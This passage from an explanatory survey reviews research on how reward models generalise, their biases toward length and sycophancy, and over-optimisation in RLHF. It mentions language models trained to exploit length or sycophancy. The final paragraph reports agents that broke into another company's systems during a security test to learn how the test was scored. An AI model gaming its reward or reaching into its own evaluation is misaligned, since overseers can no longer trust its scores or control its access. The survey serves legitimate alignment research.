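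Reward models scored about 20 points lower here than on the original RewardBench, but much of this drop could come from choosing among four answers instead of two. If a reward model picks the better of two answers 90 percent of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will rank a good answer above three bad ones only $0.9^3$, or 73 percent, of the time. The drop is therefore weak evidence that reward models fail on unfamiliar prompts. The large differences between domains are more informative, since the same 8-billion-parameter model almost always picks the answer that stays on topic, but a third of the time it fails to pick the one that follows an exact instruction.

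*Divergent Paths* (2026) trains reward models on records of language-model agents at work, then tests them on new agents and new benchmarks. Scores measure how well a reward model separates good runs from bad, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On agents whose records they had never seen, reward models trained on one agent's records averaged 0.795. Adding a second agent's records on the same tasks raised this to 0.835, close to the 0.86 or so for familiar agents. On unfamiliar benchmarks, however, the trained reward models did no better than a network without this training, and sometimes did worse, regardless of how many agents' records they were trained on.

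Another recent test found small gains from training in other domains. *RM-OPD* (2026) trains a specialist in each of three domains, combines them into one reward model, and tests it on ordinary chat. The combined model chose correctly 61.0 percent of the time, up from 59.4 percent before training, while a reward model trained on all three domains at once fell to 58.1 percent. The combined model was also ahead by 5 to 7 points on two other tests of writing, but behind by almost 3 points on a third. Neither method came near the accuracy of the best reward models in familiar domains, although the tests differ too much for an exact comparison.

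### From easy problems to hard ones

People can't reliably judge answers to problems that are too hard for them. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) notes that physicists who have or are working towards doctorates get up to 40 percent of some physics problems wrong. So developers may have to train a reward model on easy problems and hope that it can judge hard ones.

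Leike and colleagues based reward modelling on the assumptions that a model can learn people's intentions accurately enough and that, for many tasks, evaluating a result is easier than producing it. The second assumption gives a reason for hope, because a reward model doesn't have to solve a hard problem to recognise a mistake in a solution. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) tested this with PRM800K, which contains human judgments on the individual steps of maths solutions. It trained reward models on the easiest three levels of problems, then used them to weight candidate solutions to harder problems and to provide the reward in reinforcement learning. It concluded that an evaluator trained on easy problems can help a model improve on hard ones.

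Results for models that solve problems themselves are more mixed. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* found that a model shown third-grade examples did almost as well on college questions as one shown college examples. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) sorted problems into finer levels of difficulty and found only limited transfer in either direction. On one set of reasoning problems, models trained on the hardest level got worse at easy questions. The paper concludes that the difficulty of the training data limits how far a model generalises.

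Maths is also a favourable case for generalisation. The same rules determine whether one line follows from another in easy and hard proofs, and it's often possible to check the final answer. But the owner's reasons for wanting a clean kitchen may not apply when health and pride conflict. Success on hard maths problems is therefore good evidence that reward models can extrapolate a stable standard, but much weaker evidence that they can generalise when the standard itself is uncertain.

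### Reward models that reason or follow criteria

An ordinary reward model scores an answer directly, while newer ones generate reasoning first. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) describes DeepSeek-GRM, which generates principles for judging an answer and then a critique based on them. Developers can run it several times on the same answer and combine the results.

Some evidence suggests that writing an assessment before giving a score helps most far from the training data. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) compares two networks that estimate how well a language model's attempt at a problem will turn out. One writes an assessment before giving its estimate, while the other outputs a number directly. The network that writes an assessment had a modestly lower mean squared error on problems like those in training, and less than half the other's error on much harder competition problems.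 Both may still have become less accurate on the harder problems, because these results only compare one network with the other. The networks also estimate future success rather than the quality of a finished answer, and a final answer in maths is either right or wrong, so their task is better defined than predicting most human preferences.

Reward models trained with written criteria can still reward behaviour that the criteria discourage. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) builds reward models that score answers as a weighted sum of items in a rubric. The weights come from the judgments of language models, which received Anthropic's published principles for its Claude models as a guide. Those principles explicitly discourage sycophancy, meaning flattery or agreement with users regardless of the facts. Yet the reward model trained on judgments by Google's Gemma gave sycophancy a positive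 weight. The training data consisted of feedback on poems and maths solutions, but the bias also appeared in feedback on arguments, and with all three language models tested.

The reward model had generalised the judge's bias to a new kind of text. Because the rubric has a separate item for sycophancy, which an ordinary reward model lacks, the designers could see the mistake and force that weight to be negative. The researchers also suggest leaving some information out of the rubric so that a reward model is less able to learn from it. For example, if no item refers to a person's gender, it is harder for the model to reproduce a judge's gender bias. However, leaving features out is safe only when designers know that those features shouldn't affect the reward. In the earlier example of the grandmother's urn, a missing feature led to a serious mistake.

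### Shortcuts in style

Good answers tend to be longer and better laid out than bad ones, so a reward model can predict many choices from style alone. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists shortcuts that are easy to measure: the number of characters, paragraphs, exclamation marks and bold passages, and the share of words copied from the question.

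Suppose people prefer the longer answer in 70 percent of comparisons. A reward model that looks only at length would be right 70 percent of the time on new comparisons from the same source, and collecting a hundred times as much data would not change that proportion. To expose the shortcut, designers need a test that concentrates on cases where length and quality conflict. *BiasReducer* (2026) builds such a test from human votes on chatbot answers. It keeps only pairs in which the person preferred the shorter answer even though the other was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting, so a model that always chose the longer answer would get every pair wrong.

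Ordinary reward models do badly on tests of this kind. *RM-Distiller* (2026) reports that a standard model trained with the Bradley–Terry formula "collapses" on a test of superficial biases, while one that also learned from a language model's more detailed judgments did much better. *One Bias After Another* (2026) finds that even state-of-the-art reward models are still biased towards agreement with the user, confident wording and the writing styles of particular language models.

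*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting one bias at a time shifts optimisation pressure to others. It cites earlier work in which training a language model to exploit either length or sycophancy also increased the other. It also warns against treating every link between length and reward as a mistake, because longer answers often contain more information. Simply subtracting points for length may therefore penalise good answers.

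### Whether a better test score means a better language model

In everyday use, a reward model's accuracy matters less than the quality of the answers it leads to. Malik and colleagues had one language model write 16 answers to each question in seven standard tests, then had each of 113 reward models pick the best answer. The reward models' RewardBench 2 scores correlated strongly (0.87) with the quality of their picks.

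They then used 17 reward models to train the same language model with PPO. Before training, it averaged 54.1 on nine tests, while a comparable model trained directly on comparisons scored 60.3. Very weak reward models gave poor results, but those that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 on RewardBench 2 all brought the language model to roughly 60.3. Beyond a moderate level, the reward model's accuracy mattered less than its match with the language model. Results dropped sharply if the two had started from different base models, or if the reward model's training prompts differed from those used in PPO. Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely improved the language model.

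These results suggest that developers should build the reward model and the language model from the same base model, but *One Bias After Another* points to a risk. A reward model that prefers its own base model's style may give inflated scores to a language model that shares that style. Malik and colleagues measured their gains on outside tests, so those gains were real, but without such tests developers could mistake inflated scores for better answers.

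Other measurements also show that accuracy is a poor guide to the results of training. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the best reward models of the time, higher scores on the original RewardBench went with worse results. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) ranks reward models by how well they judge answers for particular people. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.37 with the ranking after PPO (1 would be perfect agreement), compared with 0.03 and 0.14 for two older tests.

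Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, offer a partial explanation, which is that some mistakes matter much more than others. In a simplified model of training, the tendency to give an answer $y$ grows at a rate of

$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - V\big),$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the current probability of the answer, $r(y)$ is its estimated reward and $V$ is the average estimated reward. Suppose a language model gives a poor answer worth 0 half the time, a mediocre answer worth 0.6 with probability 45 percent, and an excellent answer worth 1 with probability 5 percent. The average is 0.32. The mediocre answer then grows at a rate of $0.45 \times 0.28 = 0.126$, and the excellent one at only $0.05 \times 0.68 = 0.034$. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer 0, the average falls to 0.05. The excellent answer now grows at a rate of 0.048 and the mediocre one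 shrinks. A less accurate reward model has led to faster progress, and Shang and colleagues prove that attraction to mediocre answers can otherwise delay it for an arbitrarily long time.

They also prove that large errors on very improbable answers have almost no effect at first. This is reassuring for situations far from the data, but the guarantee weakens quickly as training continues. Suppose that features have length at most 1, errors are at most 1, and the policy trained on the reward model must stay within a distance of 0.01 of the policy trained on the true reward. The guarantee then covers answers with a total initial probability of about one in a million after one unit of training time, and only about one in 24 billion after two. When Shang and colleagues adjusted the standard accuracy measure to give harmful mistakes more weight, it usually predicted the results of RLHF better,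 although the correlation was still sometimes weak.

### When higher predicted reward means worse answers

Over-optimisation occurs when predicted reward keeps rising while true reward falls. It is hard to measure with people because it requires human judgments of a great many answers. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore used a large reward model in place of human judges. They treated its scores as the true reward and used its choices to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised language models against the smaller reward models.

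Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised language model and the original. When the smaller reward model picked the best of $N$ answers, the true reward followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, for example, the true reward is highest, at 1, when $d$ is 2, which corresponds to choosing among about 147 answers. With about 22,000 answers, $d$ is 3 and the true reward has dropped to 0.75. Gao and colleagues settled on this formula using data up to $N = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, they found a similar curve, $d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d)$.

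Larger reward models and more data raised the true reward. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, however, reward models of any size did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation but did not over-optimise more. Penalising KL divergence had the same effect on true reward as stopping training earlier, though the researchers suspected this result depended on their settings.

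The fall in true reward also shows that random errors can't be the whole explanation. If estimates differed from the true reward only by independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as the reward, half of any predicted improvement would be real, so the true reward would rise more slowly than predicted but never fall. The reward model must therefore make some systematic errors on the outputs that optimisation reaches.

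Training without a separate reward model doesn't avoid overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits language models that learn directly from comparisons. Correcting for response length didn't solve the problem and may have made it worse.

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If the language model can move a KL divergence of at most $K$ from its starting point, and the reward model learns from $M$ comparisons, they prove that the improvement in true reward is at most

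$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ measures how much true reward varies between answers, and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The proof assumes that the rewards of different answers are independent. The comparisons then give no reason to expect an above-average reward from an answer that appears in none of them, so the best policy picks the winner among at most $2M$ compared answers. With $p = 0.01$ and no limit on $K$, 10,000 comparisons allow an improvement of at most $3.3\sigma$, and a million raise that limit by just over a third, to $4.5\sigma$.

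The researchers tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the source of true rewards. Smaller models learned from between 600 and 300,000 of its choices, then picked among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest reward model, the highest true reward reached was almost exactly linear in $\sqrt{\log M}$ ($R^2 = 0.992$). A plain logarithm fitted nearly as well (0.990), but linear fits to $\sqrt{M}$ and $M$ were much worse. When the researchers made a third of the choices wrong at random, the pattern remained, with a slightly looser fit.

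The good fit doesn't establish the explanation. The test prompts weren't in the training data, so the reward models had to score answers that nobody had compared, and the theory allows for this only through the value of $p$. The reward models still improved the answers, which is good evidence that they extrapolate to new prompts of a familiar kind, with answers written by a familiar model. But another reward model measured the improvement. If both models make the same mistake, perhaps because of similar pretraining, an experiment of this design will count it as correct.

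### Refreshing the comparisons

Developers often respond to over-optimisation by collecting new comparisons of the language model's latest answers, so the data covers its current behaviour better. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studied four rounds of this. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, used in place of people, labelled preferences between new answers to 1,000 instructions. A much smaller reward model was trained on these labels, and a 410-million-parameter language model was trained on the smaller model's scores.

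After a single round of comparisons, pushing the language model far enough from its starting point drove the true reward below that of the original model. After four rounds, the true reward stayed positive even that far out. This held even for reward models trained only on the latest 1,000 or so comparisons, so the improvement didn't come just from having more data. Combining the comparisons from all four rounds worked best. Gains became small after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained in every setup tested.

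The most reliable method was to restart from the original language model in every round and train it with the improved reward model. Training that continued from the latest version often failed to undo earlier over-optimisation, even with better rewards. The models were very small by current standards, and larger reward models made some of the alternatives more competitive, so the ranking of methods may not hold at larger scales.

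Fresh comparisons can correct a reward model only if the evaluators recognise what is wrong with the new answers and the agent doesn't interfere with the evaluation process. In August 2026, OpenAI and METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported on OpenAI agents that had broken into another company's systems during a security test. METR concluded that the agents had acted mainly to learn how the test was scored. Agents can therefore gain access to the process that evaluates them in ways that a dataset of compared answers doesn't cover.
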